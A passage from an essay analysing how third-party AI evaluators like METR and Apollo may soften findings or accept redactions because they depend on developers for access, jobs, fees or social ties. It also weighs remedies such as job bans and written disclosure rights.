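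One result was that any company could withdraw before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Four companies took part to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew after seeing a bad draft.

METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It reported redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed several interesting details without a note in the text. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

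The last of these is the least worrying, since a careful author would often cut such a claim anyway. The high bar for contesting redactions matters more because it concerns information METR considered interesting. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows they were wrong. It deserves credit for explaining this, particularly since most evaluators never have. But the account is direct evidence that an evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with developers changed what the public saw, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators' hopes of a job.

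### Needing access and wanting a job

An evaluator can be cooperative because one of its staff wants a job at the developer, or because the organisation wants access for its next assessment. These motives look the same from outside because either way the evaluator contests fewer redactions and words its findings more gently.

The prospect of a job and the need for data put pressure on different people. A METR researcher who would never join a developer still loses out if Anthropic stops sharing data with METR. METR's leaders may feel the pressure to keep access most, because they are responsible for the organisation's future.

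Hoping for a job and needing access should produce different patterns. Someone hoping for a job has most reason to favour the company most likely to hire them, while an organisation that needs access has reason to be gentle with every developer it works with. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR offered all four companies the same chance to withdraw quietly and avoided comparing them with each other, which looks more like the effect of needing access.

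The study design that worked on patent examiners compares how the same person treats a future employer and other firms, so it could miss leniency that an AI evaluator shows to every developer. If an evaluator were equally gentle with all of them to keep its access, the comparison would show no difference and the evaluator would look impartial.

A ban on evaluators joining developers would reduce only the job motive. In the earlier invented example, an evaluator who reported a serious flaw lost $4,000 in expected pay if the developer redacted the finding. A ban would remove that loss, but METR would still have to worry about being invited back. If the findings were public, the same evaluator gained $20,000 by being tough, because other developers noticed the skill. A ban would remove that reward too, which would make the evaluator more lenient because there would be less to counteract the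 need for access.

Money can have the same effect as access. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, and it doesn't accept fees that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but Apollo could still hope for another contract. METR takes no money from developers, so it avoids this problem, but it still needs their data and free use of their models.

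Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but the objection still applies. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, whereas bank examiners can demand information by law. The cancelled check on computing power is an example of this dependence on Anthropic's permission.

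Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Friendship gives evaluators another reason to be gentle, and neither a ban on job moves nor a guaranteed right of access would remove it.

METR's experience in 2026 suggests there are limits to how much the need for access constrains an evaluator. In May it publicly judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in August Anthropic let it in for eleven weeks. Anthropic may have thought that shutting out a critic would look worse than the criticism. A less prominent evaluator, or one dealing with a company that cared less about its reputation for safety, might not have been invited back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

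Written terms can reduce the pressure without changing who works where. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used its own judgement about which redactions to mention, so each mention could look like a complaint. For the November assessment, it had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. Reporting redactions became routine, and METR could do it without seeming confrontational. A legal right to the data would reduce the pressure more, provided that the developer didn't also choose the evaluator. The Illinois law lets developers hire their own auditors, so an auditor will still have a reason to act in ways that make a developer likely to hire it again.
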